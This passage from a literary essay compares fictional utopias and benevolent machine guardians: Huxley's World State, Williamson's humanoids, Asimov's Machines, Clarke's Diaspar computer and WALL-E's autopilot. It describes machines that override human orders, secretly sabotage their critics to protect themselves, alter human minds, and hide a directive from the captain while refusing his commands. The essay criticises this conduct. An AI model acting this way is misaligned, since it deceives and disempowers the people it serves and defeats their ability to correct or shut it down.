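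These people are losing something by their own standards, even if they can't name it. Mond might reply that they are manufacturing faults, and that better conditioning would remove such longings. But that would not excuse depriving embryos of oxygen to stunt them. Someone who damaged a baby's brain and then kept him amused as an adult would still have done him a terrible wrong, even if he sincerely said he was enjoying himself. The objection is weaker for the upper castes, who keep their intelligence and lose mainly art, attachment and truth. It is harder to say whether those matter to a person who doesn't miss them. Philosophers and psychologists have studied a similar question by asking people whether they would plug into an "experience machine" that supplied pleasant illusions.

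John's time alone after leaving London comes closer to a good argument against comfort than anything he says. He moves to an abandoned lighthouse in Surrey and starts to make a bow. After weeks of pressing switches, he delights in work that takes skill and patience, and he notices that he is singing. This suggests that comfort had deprived him of a kind of happiness, and Mond would have to answer that complaint because he defends his society by the happiness it provides. But John came to the lighthouse to atone for his mother's death, so he is ashamed of the singing and whips himself. Sightseers arrive by helicopter to watch, and he finally kills himself.

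### Islands for people who don't fit

In the World State, Alphas at least can refuse some of what they are given. Bernard often turns down *soma*, and Helmholtz gives up his committees and girlfriends for a while. They face gossip and official warnings as a result. They can't refuse the monthly adrenalin treatment.

People who remain difficult go to an island. Bernard sobs and begs when he hears this, but Mond says the punishment is a reward, because the islands are full of the most interesting men and women in the world. He offers Helmholtz a choice of climates. Helmholtz asks for a bad one, which he thinks will help his writing, and accepts the Falklands.

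Exile to an island is a real way out, and far kinder than Forster's Homelessness, since the exiles can live and work there. But the Controllers decide who leaves. John asks to go with his friends, and Mond refuses because he wants to continue the experiment of keeping him in civilisation. An unhappy Delta would not know what to ask for. Exile also helps the government by removing anyone who might give other people ideas. Mond remarks that without the islands he supposes he would have to put dissenters in the lethal chamber. He seems to be joking, but nothing in the World State's constitution would stop him from doing so.

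### Huxley's second thoughts

In a 1946 foreword, Huxley said the novel's most serious defect was that it gave John only two alternatives, an insane life in Utopia or a primitive life that was hardly less strange. When he wrote the book, he had found this idea amusing and thought it might well be true. He also admitted that John often talks more sensibly than his upbringing would allow. If he rewrote the book, he said, he would add a community of exiles from the World State living inside the Reservation, with a decentralised economy, politics based on voluntary cooperation, and technology fitted to people rather than people to technology. This third option weakens Mond's defence of the World State, which depends on misery being the only alternative.

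Huxley later became more worried that rulers would attempt something like the World State. He had set the novel six hundred years ahead, but came to think such a society might arrive within a century. He wrote that an efficient dictatorship would govern slaves who needed no coercion "because they love their servitude".

Huxley returned to the subject in a book of essays, *Brave New World Revisited* (1958), where he argued that rewards control people better than punishments do, so the future was more likely to resemble his novel than George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. The novelist Margaret Atwood, in an *Introduction* to *Brave New World*, likewise calls its regime a "softer form of totalitarianism" than Orwell's. Huxley pointed out that no court can order a jailer to produce a captive mind, as it can a prisoner's body, because the captive thinks he is free and will never complain. That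 is a fair description of Lenina, but the principle is dangerous because anyone can use it to dismiss the opinion of a contented person he disagrees with. It needs to be supported by facts about how the person came to be content, such as the 47,000 repetitions.

Some of Huxley's forecasts were wrong. He called it a pretty safe bet that within twenty years every overpopulated, underdeveloped country would be under totalitarian rule, but India was a democracy in 1978. He also described a route to servitude that requires no breeding or conditioning, which is much closer to Forster and Wells than to his own novel. A bird that can feed itself well without flying will give up its wings, as the dodo did, and he feared that well-fed people would give up self-government in the same way. But he expected them to demand it back whenever food ran short, which suggests that he thought this kind of dependence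 easier to reverse than the kind in his novel.

His last novel, *Island* (1962), describes the missing third alternative at full length. The people of Pala, an imaginary island, take a drug that gives them visions, and they condition their babies. While feeding her child, a mother strokes it, brings it into contact with an animal or another person, and repeats the word "good", so that the child grows up friendly and trusting. The techniques closely resemble those of the World State, but *soma* stops troubling thoughts, whereas the Palanese use their drug to see themselves and the world more clearly. Few readers object to the glands that Banks later gave the citizens of the Culture, which release drugs on demand.

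By the time he wrote *Island*, Huxley evidently no longer thought that drugs or early training were enough to condemn a society. Every upbringing shapes a child's wants before the child can judge them. The Palanese try to give children more to love, whereas the World State trained children to dislike flowers because enjoying them was free. Pala falls because a neighbouring dictator who wants its oil sends in soldiers, not because its people are comfortable.

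## With Folded Hands and The Evitable Conflict: protection that cannot be refused

The robots in Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), called humanoids, follow a single rule, the Prime Directive, which is "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". Mustapha Mond could explain what each of his policies sacrificed and why he thought it justified, but the humanoids do not weigh what people lose against the harm they prevent. Soon after they reach the small town of Two Rivers, they have taken away most of what its people like doing, and by the end they are operating on the brains of those who object.

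Williamson wrote the story just after the Second World War. According to Galaxy Press's *The Story Behind Jack Williamson's With Folded Hands*, the atomic bomb had made him fear that well-meant inventions could end in disaster. He traced the story's emotional force to his early childhood on an isolated frontier, where adults tried to protect him from every hazard. He was also responding to Isaac Asimov, whose robots must never injure people or let them come to harm. Stoddard notes in *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of "benevolence"* that kindly robots were already familiar to readers of *Astounding Science Fiction*, the magazine that printed the story, and that Williamson took a different view of them.

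Three years later Asimov published "The Evitable Conflict", in which machines with nearly the same purpose run the world's economy and the leading expert on robots approves of this. The machines in both stories practise *paternalism*, which means overriding or steering people's choices for their own good.

### From stop lights to surgery

The takeover of Two Rivers starts as a sales campaign. The humanoids offer every household a free trial, and Aurora Underhill accepts one. Her husband, who sells clumsy older androids, orders the humanoid out of the house, but it replies that it can't leave unless she asks. The family can still refuse at this stage, but Aurora doesn't ask, because the humanoid has cooked, cleaned, done her hair and given their daughter Gay a music lesson. Meanwhile, other humanoids are taking over the shops, the bank and the trucking company, and promising complete service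 to anyone who signs over his property. Underhill won't sign, so the bank bankrupts him. Weeks or months later (Williamson is vague about it), Aurora begs to be rid of the humanoids. By then the trial is no longer optional, though nobody announced the change, and a humanoid tells her that their function is to serve all men for ever.

The humanoids' first ban is one that many people would accept. After Underhill drives through a stop light, a humanoid tells him that driving is too dangerous for human beings and that every car will soon have a humanoid driver. The humanoids then take the darts, exercise clubs, archery set and workshop tools from the house. When Underhill sarcastically asks for wooden blocks, they tell him that wood is dangerously hard and can splinter, but that he may have plastic ones. Aurora loses her stove, kitchen knives and needles. She also loses sweets, because being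 even slightly overweight shortens life, and novels, because they are about unhappy people in dangerous situations. Only a humanoid can open the windows or run a bath, since a person might jump or drown.

Each of these bans applies the Directive correctly. A father deciding whether to give his ten-year-old a pocketknife weighs the chance of a cut finger against what the boy will enjoy and learn. The humanoids consider only the risk. The Directive requires them to prevent even the slightest harm and gives them no reason to value whittling, so they ban the knife however small the risk. The words "serve and obey" don't help, because an order to permit a risk conflicts with guarding people from harm, and the humanoids put guarding first.

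Gay's violin is a different case because the humanoids never forbid it. They teach her very well, and she gives it up because she could never be as good as they are. "It just isn't any use", she tells her father. Someone else might have kept playing, as plenty of people enjoy chess even though a phone can beat them. But Gay wanted to be a great musician, and the humanoids' skill would have threatened that ambition even if they had let everyone keep their knives and cars.

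The bans make people miserable, which the humanoids also count as harm. They can't lift the bans, so they change the people instead. Aurora's lodger Sledge, a sick old man who turns out to have invented the humanoids, says that on his own planet many people needed "brain surgery, drugs, and hypnosis" to be happy. He learned this after a man broke into his office to kill him. The humanoids took the attacker to an operating room. When Sledge next saw the man, he was grinning in bed and whispering that he liked the humanoids.

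At the end of the story the humanoids operate on Sledge as well. They tell Underhill that they have removed a benign tumour that made the old man believe, falsely, that he had created them. Underhill knows they have removed Sledge's memories and scientific knowledge. A humanoid drives him home and asks whether anything is wrong. He says he has just discovered that he is perfectly happy, adds "You won't have to operate on me", and sits with his hands folded because there is nothing left for him to do.

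After this, Sledge and Underhill would both tell anyone who surveyed Two Rivers that they are happy. Sledge would mean it, because surgery has removed his reasons to be unhappy, but Underhill would say it out of terror. Huxley's conditioning, by contrast, produced people who meant what they said. The humanoids claim to have learned how to make all men happy, but they have made people's reports useless for checking that claim, because fear and surgery produce the same answer.

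### Why Sledge can't change the rule

Sledge had a respectable reason for making the Directive hard to alter. As a young physicist he discovered a new force, and rival armies used it to destroy almost all life on his planet, Wing IV. He then tried to build robots that nobody could use for war. Politicians and military adventurers wanted robots without such limits to loot other planets, and he had to go into hiding to finish the work. If owners could have edited the Directive, people like these could have removed its limits.

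He therefore put all the humanoids' intelligence into one great brain, Humanoid Central, and designed it to defend the Directive against any human meddling. He also exempted himself, so that the humanoids could not touch him, enter his home or interfere with his freedom unless he asked. When he saw how people were living under his invention, he went to the tower to change the relays. The humanoids overpowered him and put him on a ship. They explained that his exemption ranked below the Directive, and that he had become as dangerous as any other man now that he wanted to change the Directive.

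Sledge understands the humanoids perfectly, whereas nobody in "The Machine Stops" understands the whole system well enough to mend it. But he gave the humanoids no way to distinguish a repair from an attack. Central stops an inventor who has found a flaw just as it stops a warlord who wants an army, because both are trying to alter the Directive. The autopilot in *WALL-E* keeps following an old order in much the same way.

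Nearly fifty years later, in the flat above Underhill's garage, Sledge builds a weapon meant to set off a nuclear reaction in the seas of Wing IV, 109 light-years away. It fails because the humanoids have shielded Central with a screen they copied from the man who tried to kill Sledge. They knew about the project and let him finish it because the reaction will give them unlimited power to serve mankind on every world. Sledge collapses, and the humanoid beside him does not help because Sledge's exemption still forbids it. He gives up the exemption to get medical care, and by the next day he has forgotten who he was.

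His exemption is the only lasting right of refusal in the story. He must either live without any help from the humanoids or accept everything they think is good for him, so he can't take the heart medicine but decline the brain surgery.

Readers disagree about whether "With Folded Hands" is about machines. The Libertarian Futurist Society put it in its Prometheus Hall of Fame in 2018 as a notable work in favour of freedom. In a comment published by Galaxy Press, Richard Centner, a retired army officer who knew Williamson, recalls praising the story as a picture of well-intentioned tyranny. Williamson seemed shocked and told him it was about misused technology. Centner's reading fits most of the bans, which would be just as hateful if human inspectors enforced them. But the disaster depends on the machines never relenting, whereas human inspectors would get tired, take bribes or make exceptions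 for their own children.

### The ending of The Humanoids

Williamson continued the idea in a novel, *The Humanoids* (1949), set about ninety years later on another planet. The humanoids halt the research of a physicist named Clay Forester because they consider it too dangerous. When his wife complains of boredom, they give her a drug that erases her memory and leaves her cheerful. Forester joins a band of rebels with psychic powers who hope to reach Wing IV and rewrite the Directive. They fail, and the humanoids treat Forester's mind against his will. He wakes thirty years later with no wish to resist, and finds that the rebel leader has also become enthusiastic about the humanoids.

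Critics disagree about this ending. The Kirkus review of *The Humanoids* calls the original story's ending chilling but the novel more hopeful. In *An Interview with Jack Williamson*, McCaffery (1991) sees a deep ambivalence about rationality in the novel. Williamson told him he had meant the ending as a tragedy, seen through the eyes of people brainwashed into thinking they were happy. He admitted it had come out ambiguous and said that, of perhaps fifty newspaper reviewers, no two had read it the same way.

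The confusion is easy to understand, because the reader has only Forester's word for how things turned out. In "With Folded Hands" Underhill is still himself on the last page and can report what the humanoids did to Sledge, but the novel has no such witness. Forester now believes he was wrong before his treatment and right afterwards. That may be true, but he would believe it whether or not it was, so the hopeful reading needs some evidence from outside his repaired mind.

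### The Machines' small errors

Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) takes place in a world without war or unemployment. Four computers, the Machines, work out what each region should produce, and human executives carry out their instructions. Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, has noticed small faults. LitCharts' *I, Robot* lists a canal in Mexico that is two months late, a shortfall at the mercury mines of Almaden and a hydroponics plant that is laying off workers. A perfect planner shouldn't make even small mistakes, so Byerley asks the Machines about them. According to Shmoop's *I, Robot "The Evitable Conflict" Summary*, they reply that "the matter admits of no explanation". Humans alone can no longer check the Machines, because each generation helped design the next.

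Byerley visits all four regions. According to a Deseret News article on the story (2026), he finds that the errors have hurt some people and companies more than others, and that those people belong to the Society for Humanity, which wants to take power back from the Machines. He suspects that its members are ignoring the Machines' instructions in order to discredit them. He takes the problem to Susan Calvin, an expert on the minds of robots.

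Calvin disagrees. When an executive disobeys a Machine, the Machine allows for the result in its next instructions, so she thinks disobedience could not cause lasting faults. She concludes that the Machines are causing the faults deliberately. She argues that they apply the rule against harming people, which Asimov calls the First Law, to humanity as a whole. Losing the Machines would harm humanity, so they have to protect themselves. They do this by causing just enough damage to make their opponents lose influential jobs. They won't explain, because the truth might hurt people's pride and make them unhappy.

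The humanoids reached the same conclusion. Troynovant's *Perfect Servants*, which traces both stories to the same basic rules, points out that the Prime Directive doesn't explicitly mention self-preservation. The directive still requires it, because a machine that must guard people for ever has to keep itself running, and anyone who tries to stop it becomes a danger to the people it guards.

### Did people ever have a say?

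Byerley objects that if Calvin is right, mankind has lost its say in its own future. "It never had any, really", she answers. She says people were always at the mercy of the weather, the fortunes of war, and economic and social forces they did not understand. Now the Machines understand these forces and use them for everyone's benefit. Wars and slumps are now avoidable, or "evitable", and she thinks this may be wonderful.

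Calvin is right that people never had as much control as they like to remember. No voter in 1929 chose the Depression. A textile worker who loses her job because of a price change on another continent has no more say than one who loses it because of a Machine, and she is worse off if the price change leads to ten years of unemployment. The Machines' opponents lose a position but keep their health, opinions and memories, so they suffer far less than the humanoids' opponents do.

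Before the Machines, people couldn't control the economy, but they could study it, argue about it in public and vote out a government that had managed it badly. Over time they learned to prevent some disasters. Calvin compares the Machines with complete helplessness, when she ought to compare them with this slow, partial control. People lose even that under the Machines, which, unlike a drought, can identify their critics and get them dismissed, and nobody tells the public why.

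The secrecy also undermines Calvin's evidence. She concludes that the faults are intentional because the Machines are too good to make mistakes. On that reasoning, a canal confirms that the Machines are wise whether it opens late or on time. If a Machine did go wrong, neither she nor Byerley could find out. Asimov also makes a joke at the expense of human government, because an earlier story leaves it unclear whether Byerley is himself a robot.

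### Opposite moods

The difference in mood comes partly from what each guardian protects. The humanoids have to keep each person from every harm, so they can't overlook even a darning needle. The Machines look after humanity as a whole, which cut fingers don't threaten, so they can leave carpenters their saws and children their skates, and most people's days go on as before. This is an advantage, but a machine that protects humanity may hurt individuals when it thinks humanity will benefit overall. In the story the Machines harm only a few careers, though nothing in Calvin's version of the First Law would prevent them from doing greater harm.

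Williamson's story is more frightening partly because of how it is told. It takes place in a house where things keep disappearing, and the people who lose them are a salesman, his wife and their children. Asimov's takes place in a study, where two powerful people discuss the losses of others. His plot might be as frightening if it were told by a dismissed engineer who did his job properly and can't discover what went wrong. Astounding Science Fiction (1947) also printed a tagline above "With Folded Hands" saying that to protect mankind was to destroy it, so the first readers knew the story's verdict before they met a humanoid. The writers had also drawn different lessons from the Second World War. The atomic bomb frightened Williamson, while Asimov, as Googe (2017) observes, still believed that technology could help to prevent conflict.

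Almost anyone would choose Asimov's world over Williamson's, and they would be right to, because it leaves people their work, their risks and their own minds. Knowing what the humanoids have taken does Underhill no good, and even Sledge, who knows more than anyone alive, can't change anything.

As an arrangement of power, however, Asimov's world is hardly better. Executives may disobey a Machine, but it plans around them, so their refusal changes nothing. Calvin admits that she doesn't know where the Machines are leading people. She suggests that the best future for humanity might be a pastoral society with fewer people, a society of great cities, or a rigid caste system, and that the Machines would move towards it without telling anyone. People keep their ordinary lives only while the Machines consider ordinary lives best. If the Machines chose castes, citizens would have no more protection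 than Huxley's Epsilons, and might not realise for a generation that the choice had been made. Banks's Minds also manipulate people in secret at times, so secrecy alone doesn't stop readers from liking a guardian.

### A guardian that permits everything except death

In the online novel *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* (Williams, 2002), a computer bound by Asimov's laws gains the power to rearrange matter at will. It cures Caroline, an old woman dying of cancer, and then moves the whole human race into a simulated world where nobody can come to lasting harm. The computer doesn't need bans or hidden steering to keep people safe. They may have knives, fast cars or anything else they can imagine, because it can undo every injury. This would answer most of Aurora Underhill's complaints, but Caroline is bitterly unhappy. She becomes famous for having herself killed in elaborate ways, but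 she wakes up unharmed each time, so she can't refuse safety for good. Her misery suggests that some people would miss real danger even if being kept safe didn't stop them from doing anything, though Williams shows others who adapt, and most readers would probably take the cure for cancer. Caroline finally argues the computer into shutting itself down, and she and its designer find themselves in an empty wilderness. Even that escape is uncertain, because Williams later outlined a sequel in which everybody wakes up back inside the simulation.

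## The City and the Stars: a city that works forever and never changes

Diaspar, the city in Arthur C. Clarke's novel *The City and the Stars* (1956), has worked without a fault for more than a billion years, whereas Forster's Machine breaks down because nobody can repair it. Diaspar's people are healthy, cultivated and free to spend their time as they like, and no guardian takes away their knives or operates on their brains. If something is wrong with their lives, it can't be the risk that the machines will fail.

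The story takes place so far in the future that the oceans have dried up. As far as anyone in Diaspar knows, the rest of the Earth is desert. Only a young man named Alvin wants to see what is outside. He finds a way out and discovers Lys, a green country of villages whose people are born, grow old and die. He then travels to the stars in an ancient ship, learns that the history he was taught is false, and brings the two societies back into contact.

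### How the city lasts

Machines usually wear out because their parts rub against each other, so Diaspar's engineers followed the rule "No machine may contain any moving parts". They went further by storing the city itself as information. The Memory Banks hold a full description of every street and wall, and the machines keep the city's matter matched to it, so no wall can crumble for good while the Memory Banks survive. The Central Computer, a conscious intelligence made up of the city's machines working together, runs the whole system.

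Diaspar stores its people too. A citizen walks out of the Hall of Creation with a nearly adult body and no memories. A couple act as his guardians and a tutor teaches him, and after about twenty years he begins to remember his earlier lives. After about a thousand years, he chooses which memories to keep and returns to the Hall. His body ceases to exist, and the Memory Banks keep his mind until he walks out again, perhaps a hundred thousand years later.

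About ten million people are alive at any one time. Alvin's tutor, Jeserac, tells him that these are only a hundredth of the citizens, so there must be roughly a billion in all. That fraction matches each citizen living for one thousand years in every hundred thousand. Grand Central Arena's *On My Shelves* puts the gap between lives at a few million years, but that would leave the streets far emptier than Clarke describes. With one life every hundred thousand years, an average citizen would have had about ten thousand lives over a billion years.

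Jeserac thinks this arrangement gives people "immortality, but not stagnation", because the mixture of people in the streets is always changing. The mixture does keep changing and hardly ever repeats, but the city always draws it from the same fixed set of people.

### How it stays the same

Diaspar has no children, which is probably the main reason it doesn't change. A child may turn out unlike anyone before her, and she asks questions that adults have stopped asking. Guardians in Diaspar instead receive someone with an adult's body and a character that the Memory Banks have stored since the city began. He is ignorant for twenty years, but then his old memories return and he becomes more or less the person he was in his previous life.

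People satisfy their taste for adventure in sagas, simulations so complete that they seem real. Grand Central Arena compares them to *World of Warcraft*. The novel opens inside one, with Alvin and his friends fighting their way out of an underground cave. When Alvin suggests going up to look at the outside of the mountain, the saga abruptly ends because it doesn't include an outside. His friends, who would rather stay indoors even in a simulation, are annoyed because he has spoiled other sagas in the same way.

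The city's people stay indoors because they are terrified of open space. Alvin finds a place high in the city wall from which he can see the desert and the stars, but nobody else is "willing or able to bear the vistas" (Gaydosik, 2019). Everyone also knows a story that seems to justify the fear. In it, humanity ruled the stars until the Invaders drove it back to Earth and let it survive on condition that it never left again. The story is untrue, but the fear stops people from going outside, where they might find that out.

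The Invaders never existed. Humans and other species had tried to create a mind without a body, and their first attempt, the Mad Mind, devastated much of the galaxy before they could imprison it. Their second attempt succeeded. Later, most of the galaxy's civilisation left to answer a call from the other side of the universe. Diaspar and Lys descend from people who wanted no part in any of this.

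Diaspar's founders then made sure that their descendants would feel the same. Near the end of the novel, Jeserac enters a saga in which Yarlan Zey, one of the founders, explains that they "redesigned the human spirit, robbing it of ambition and the fiercer passions". They wanted people to be content with the world they still had. Huxley's Controllers wanted the same thing, but they had to condition every new generation, and a Controller such as Mond could have decided to stop. The founders of Diaspar did the work once and stored the result. Nobody alive in Alvin's time ordered the fear or profits from it, and hardly anyone knows that the founders put it there.

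Clarke devised most of this machinery when he rewrote the book. In the earlier version, *Against the Fall of Night*, published in a magazine in 1948, people also fear the outside and believe in the Invaders. But they are just very long-lived, and Alvin is an ordinary child, the first born in the city for seven thousand years. Their sameness could come from the weariness of great age, which would be sad but nobody's fault. In the 1956 version somebody planned the sameness, so a reader can ask whether the plan was justified. The planners had also worried about what they were doing.

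### The Jester and the Uniques

The founders of Diaspar thought that a perfectly orderly society would eventually decay, so they built in two sources of disorder. One is the office of Jester. Every so often a Jester upsets the city with an elaborate practical joke or an attack on a cherished belief. Fewer than two hundred citizens have the temperament for the job. The law protects them from most of the consequences, though a Jester who goes too far may receive Diaspar's only punishment, a return to the Memory Banks before his life is over.

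The other source is the Uniques, who walk out of the Hall of Creation like everyone else but have never lived before and do not have the fear. According to Gaydosik, Alvin is one of fifteen in a billion years, or about one every 67 million years. Yarlan Zey explains that the founders wanted someone to go out at long intervals and see whether anything outside was worth knowing about.

Khedron, the Jester of Alvin's time, helps him find the way out of Diaspar. But a Jester's pranks help keep the city stable, because they use up restlessness before it can build into anything serious. Khedron enjoys disorder on that scale. When he sees that Alvin may change Diaspar permanently, he is so frightened that he goes back into the Memory Banks early, hoping to wake up when everything has settled down. The founders worried that nobody would ever leave the city, and only a Unique can, because nobody else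 wants to.

This safeguard was almost useless. Fourteen Uniques before Alvin reached Lys, but all of them stayed there, so the people of Diaspar learned nothing from them. The founders had planned for someone to leave but had not thought hard enough about how he would come back, and the city stayed shut for hundreds of millions of years longer than necessary.

### A computer that helps people leave

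Clarke makes the Central Computer Alvin's most useful ally, though its power over the city would suit a villain. It maintains the walls, stores the citizens and controls who is awake. Its Memory Banks also contain earlier states of the city, and Khedron shows Alvin how to move back through them on a screen. They find a time when an underground railway linked Diaspar to other cities. Someone later covered the station but left a secret entrance in the tomb of Yarlan Zey. The line still works, and the journey to Lys takes thirty-five minutes.

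The computer helps again when Alvin brings home an old robot. Its owner, a long-dead religious leader called the Master, had forbidden it to pass on what it knew. The Master's followers expected beings called the Great Ones to return some day. The Central Computer creates an illusion of their arrival, and the robot, believing that the time for silence is over, begins to talk. In the 1948 version, Alvin instead has a copy of the robot made without the block. The later solution suits the theme better, because the robot and the city are both carrying out the instructions of someone long dead, and the computer finds a way to release both.

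The Central Computer helps the Uniques because its instructions include them, and Clarke doesn't show that it wants people to be free. Under the same instructions, it kept the city's gates shut and its people afraid of the outside for a billion years. It preserves the choice people once made to close the city, along with their doubts about that choice.

Diaspar's founders marked out in advance a kind of person whom the computer should help to change things. This makes the computer a much better guardian than Williamson's humanoids, which treated even their own inventor as a threat. But the founders gave ordinary citizens no power to change the city. Ten million contented people could not have reopened the gates, because the founders had made sure they would not want to. The one person who did want to depended on a machine to wake him.

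### Lys

Lys looks like the healthy alternative. Its people farm, keep animals and use machines only to save labour. They have developed their minds instead, and can communicate telepathically over long distances. Alvin sees children there for the first time. Jeserac had told him that he was the first child born on Earth for at least ten million years, but he was wrong, because children were living in the villages of Lys, half an hour away by train.

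Haugaard (2022), in *Against the Fall of Night by Arthur C. Clarke*, says the earlier version is about a clash between technological advancement and human experience, with Alvin trying to bridge the gap. Some of that clash survives in the rewritten book, where people in Lys have a warmth that people in Diaspar lack. But technology can't be Diaspar's main problem if the most advanced machine on Earth does more than any human to open the city up. And Lys, with far less technology, has closed itself off almost as thoroughly.

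The people of Lys fear space travel and distrust machines. They know Diaspar exists and have kept their own existence secret from it. At first they tell Alvin he may choose whether to stay or go home. Then they withdraw the offer, and they can control other people's minds well enough to enforce the decision. Alvin expects this, so before he tries to leave, he orders the robot to carry him to Diaspar and to ignore anything he says about turning back. They do make him want to turn back, but the robot follows its original orders.

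Lys therefore shows that children, death and country life don't keep a society open. Its villagers are more affectionate than the citizens of Diaspar but no more willing to have their lives disturbed. The leaders of Lys behave worse in one respect, because they know the truth about their neighbours and deliberately hide it. Nobody now living in Diaspar chose to deceive anyone about the outside world.

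### What is wrong with Diaspar

Centauri Dreams' *Arthur C. Clarke* (2013) calls Diaspar "a high-tech monument to stasis" whose people have to overcome their inward thinking. The description is fair, but sameness does less harm than the phrase suggests. Citizens edit their memories, so they don't sit through the same life ten thousand times. In the same way, someone who has forgotten who the murderer was can enjoy a detective story again as much as the first time. Jeserac has a thousand years of mathematics and friendship in each life, more than any of Clarke's readers will get. Most people in history lived much as their grandparents had, and few thought this made their lives a waste.

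The lack of children is a better complaint. The same billion people have filled Diaspar for a billion years, and apart from the Uniques nobody new has lived there. It is hard to say whether people who never exist can be wronged, and the case against the city shouldn't depend on it. But the citizens lose something too. In Lys, Alvin notices a tenderness between people that he has never seen at home, and he suspects that love in Diaspar lacks it because nobody there is ever small and helpless. He has lived in both places and has no reason to flatter Lys, so his opinion counts for more than that of someone who has known only one.

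The ignorance is worse, because it makes the citizens' judgement that they are well off unreliable. A woman who stays in her village because she wrongly thinks the next valley is flooded hasn't really chosen the village. She might have stayed anyway, but nobody can tell until she learns the valley is dry. The people of Diaspar think the outside is empty and that leaving would bring back the Invaders. Both beliefs are false, and the founders left them no way to find out.

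The fear keeps people in Diaspar more effectively than any wall. No guard stands at the tomb, the air outside is good, and people can live in Lys, yet only a Unique is able to leave. The saga that shows Jeserac the truth also removes his fear, and afterwards he can go outside. A machine can evidently cure the fear in an afternoon, but for a billion years nobody offered the citizens that cure. They could recover most of what they had lost, whereas Forster's people might never have regained their lungs.

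Someone could reply that the people of Diaspar like their lives and that stability is a reasonable thing to want. Glenn (2016), in *Golden Age Sci-Fi 75 (43)*, takes one of Clarke's points to be that curiosity about the universe makes people human. If that were true, hardly anyone in Diaspar would be human, a harsh judgment on ten million people who paint, argue, fall in love and do no harm. Plenty of admirable people have no wish to travel. The founders also had good reason to be wary of ambition, which had produced the Mad Mind, and their city has outlasted every other on Earth. Grand Central Arena refers fondly to Diaspar and contrasts it with the domed city of the film *Logan's Run*, which provides the same pleasures but kills its people at thirty. Banks's Culture has also stayed much the same for thousands of years, and few readers think less of it for that.

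This is a good defence of staying in Diaspar, but it doesn't defend the lie or the fear. If the founders had been confident that people would prefer a stable life, they could have told the citizens about Lys and left the gates open. They apparently expected too many people to leave, or to start meddling with the universe again. They may have been right, but then the stability was their own preference, and they imposed it on everyone who came after. A city that told each citizen the truth at twenty and offered to remove the fear would be much harder to object to, even if nine in ten stayed and nothing else ever changed.

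Alvin doesn't ask anyone's permission either. He is brave and rather cold, and he opens Diaspar because he wants to know what is outside. His friend Alystra loves him but can't follow him, and Khedron would rather lose the rest of his life than see what happens. People who want to stay in the city still can, but it won't be quite the city they wanted, just as a new road changes a village even for those who never drive. That is a real loss, though it would be odd to give it the same weight as a billion years of deception.

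After visiting the stars, Alvin decides not to go back. He sends the ship, under the robot's command, to look for the people who left the galaxy. He stays on Earth, where he hopes to bring back some of the life the desert has replaced.

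## WALL-E: an autopilot that will not hand back control

Diaspar's founders arranged for their computer to let somebody out every so often, but the company that owns the starship *Axiom* in Andrew Stanton's *WALL-E* (2008) ordered its autopilot never to return to Earth, without exception. Almost seven hundred years later, the reason for the order no longer applies, but the autopilot still obeys it and has told nobody on board about it.

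SF Encyclopedia's *WALL-E* describes the film as a love story between two robots, told through mime. WALL-E is the last working rubbish compactor on an abandoned Earth. He gives a seedling to EVE, a probe sent to look for plant life, and when a rocket takes her back to the ship *Axiom*, he clings to the outside. The seedling is supposed to send the ship back to Earth, and the captain and the autopilot, Auto, fight over it for much of the film.

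### A five-year cruise

Buy n Large began as a merger between a frozen yogurt business and a maker of suits for large men, according to Typeset in the Future's *WALL·E*, an essay on the film's design. It grew until it owned every company and government in the world, and its customers buried the planet in rubbish. In 2105 the *Axiom* left on what the company advertised as a five-year cruise, while robots stayed behind to clean up. The advertisement promised an automated crew, and hover chairs so that even Grandma could join in.

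The cruise has lasted 700 years when WALL-E arrives. Passengers lie in chairs that follow lit lines on the floor, with screens floating inches from their faces. They drink their meals from cups. Two men talk by video about what to do that day, without noticing that they are side by side. In the nursery, a robot teaches toddlers that B is for Buy n Large, "your very best friend". When a passenger named John leans too far out of his chair, he falls and can't get up. Stewards divert the traffic and tell him to wait.

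Nobody treats these people badly, and they seem content, if a little bored. Much of what they have lost is attention to their surroundings. After WALL-E accidentally breaks her screen, a passenger named Mary looks around and discovers that the ship has a swimming pool.

The captain has almost nothing to decide. He has no say in where the ship goes and has never thought to ask. Robots dress him, and when he asks the computer about the reactor, the food supply and the jacuzzi, it answers "unchanged" each time. He complains that the morning announcements are the one thing he gets to do. When he oversleeps, he turns a dial that moves the artificial sun back from noon to sunrise, which changes lunch to breakfast for thousands of people.

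### The order

In 2110, when the cruise was due to end, the head of Buy n Large recorded a message for the autopilots alone. He told them that the clean-up had failed, that rising toxicity had made life on Earth unsustainable, and that it would be easier for everyone to stay in space than to fix the problem. He then issued directive A113, ordering the autopilots to take control of everything and not to return to Earth.

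Shelby Forthright's order to stay away from Earth was defensible at the time, since landing in 2110 might have killed everyone on board. But he didn't tell Auto to return once plants grew again, or let the captain overrule the order, and after he died nobody could cancel it. Similarly, if a council tells a guard to close an icy mountain road but not to reopen it after the thaw, and then dissolves, the guard may keep turning cars back after the ice has melted.

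Buy n Large also forgot to cancel its earlier plan. The ship still sends out probes every year to look for plants, and its detector will still fly the ship home as soon as somebody puts a plant inside. These arrangements contradict A113, but for centuries the conflict made no difference because every probe came back empty. The *Axiom* ran perfectly, and no captain had reason to suspect a fault.

EVE's seedling exposes the contradiction. Auto's small robot assistant, Gopher, removes the plant before the captain sees it, and Auto reports that EVE's memory is faulty. The captain, who was nervous about going home, is privately relieved.

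The captain learns about Earth almost by accident. WALL-E shakes his hand and leaves dirt on it, which he has the ship's computer analyse. The answer includes the word "earth", and he asks for a definition. Then he asks about the sea, farms, hoedowns and dancing, and stays up late looking at pictures. Auto switches off the screen and says good night, but the captain waits until it has gone and whispers another question. The computer answers him because it is separate from Auto and A113 doesn't cover it, so any earlier captain could have asked the same things.

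EVE finds the plant and brings it to the captain. Her recordings show a brown wasteland instead of the green country in his pictures, and he nearly gives up. Then he sees that the plant is wilting, waters it, and decides that Earth also needs someone to look after it. His recovery starts with the capacity to care, which Rousse thinks would be the worst thing for people to lose.

Auto refuses to fly home and tells the captain the reason is classified. When he orders it to explain, it plays him the message. He objects that the message is nearly 700 years old and that the plant proves it wrong. Auto calls this irrelevant, and by the wording of its order not to return it is, because the order didn't depend on the state of the Earth. When Auto adds that people will survive on the *Axiom*, the captain shouts that he doesn't want to survive, he wants to live.

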